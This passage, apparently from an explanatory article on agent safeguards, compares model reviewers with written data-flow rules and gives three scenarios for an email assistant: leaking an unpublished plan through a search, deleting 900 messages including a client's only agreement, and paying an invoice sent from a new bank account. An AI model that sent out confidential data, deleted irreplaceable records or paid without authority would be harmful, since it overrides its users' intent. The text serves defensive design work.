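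Yang and colleagues' results support setting rules in advance, even when a model applies them. Their reviewers improved because someone had written down what the agent could change, which is much like writing a policy. Commercial reviewers are also moving toward written rules. Auto mode has a list of services that count as inside the company, and its designers intend it never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks.

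Companies also combine the two methods. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes pairing the reviewer with a network policy that permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to Google Cloud, the model that vetoes actions in Chrome reads only a description of each proposed action, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly.

### Three decisions for Alex's assistant

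Suppose a supplier emails Alex to ask about next year's orders. To write a reply, the assistant tries to search the web for the supplier's name and a phrase from an unpublished purchasing plan. A reviewer might well approve the search because it is relevant to the email. The flow rule is simpler and more reliable here. Only a few employees may read the plan, so the software refuses the search, which would send the phrase to the search company. The search company has no need to see the phrase, so nobody needs to know why the assistant included it.

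Now suppose Alex asks the assistant to clear out old project emails, and it prepares to delete 900 messages, including the only copy of an agreement with a client. The deletion would send no data out, and no outsider has influenced the decision, so the flow rules allow it. A reviewer has to judge whether Alex meant to include the agreement, and may get this wrong because "old" could mean many things. The reviewer would do better if the assistant first asked Alex for a clear limit, such as projects that closed more than two years ago. The company could also have the mail tool keep deleted messages for a month, which would make a wrong judgement much less harmful.

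Payments need both kinds of check. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices, and one arrives by email with a new bank account number. A reviewer might approve the payment because Alex asked for it. A flow rule that accepts account numbers only from the company's own supplier records would block the payment, whether the email is fraudulent or the supplier has changed banks. Someone can then call the supplier on a phone number already in those records.

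Even when the account is confirmed, Alex may not want to pay. The supplier may have delivered only half the order, or the assistant may have paid the same invoice last week. The payment would go to the right account in either case, so the flow rule would allow it. A reviewer could catch both problems by checking the order, the delivery record and earlier payments in the company's own systems, without reading the supplier's email. If the records disagree, it should ask Alex before the assistant pays.
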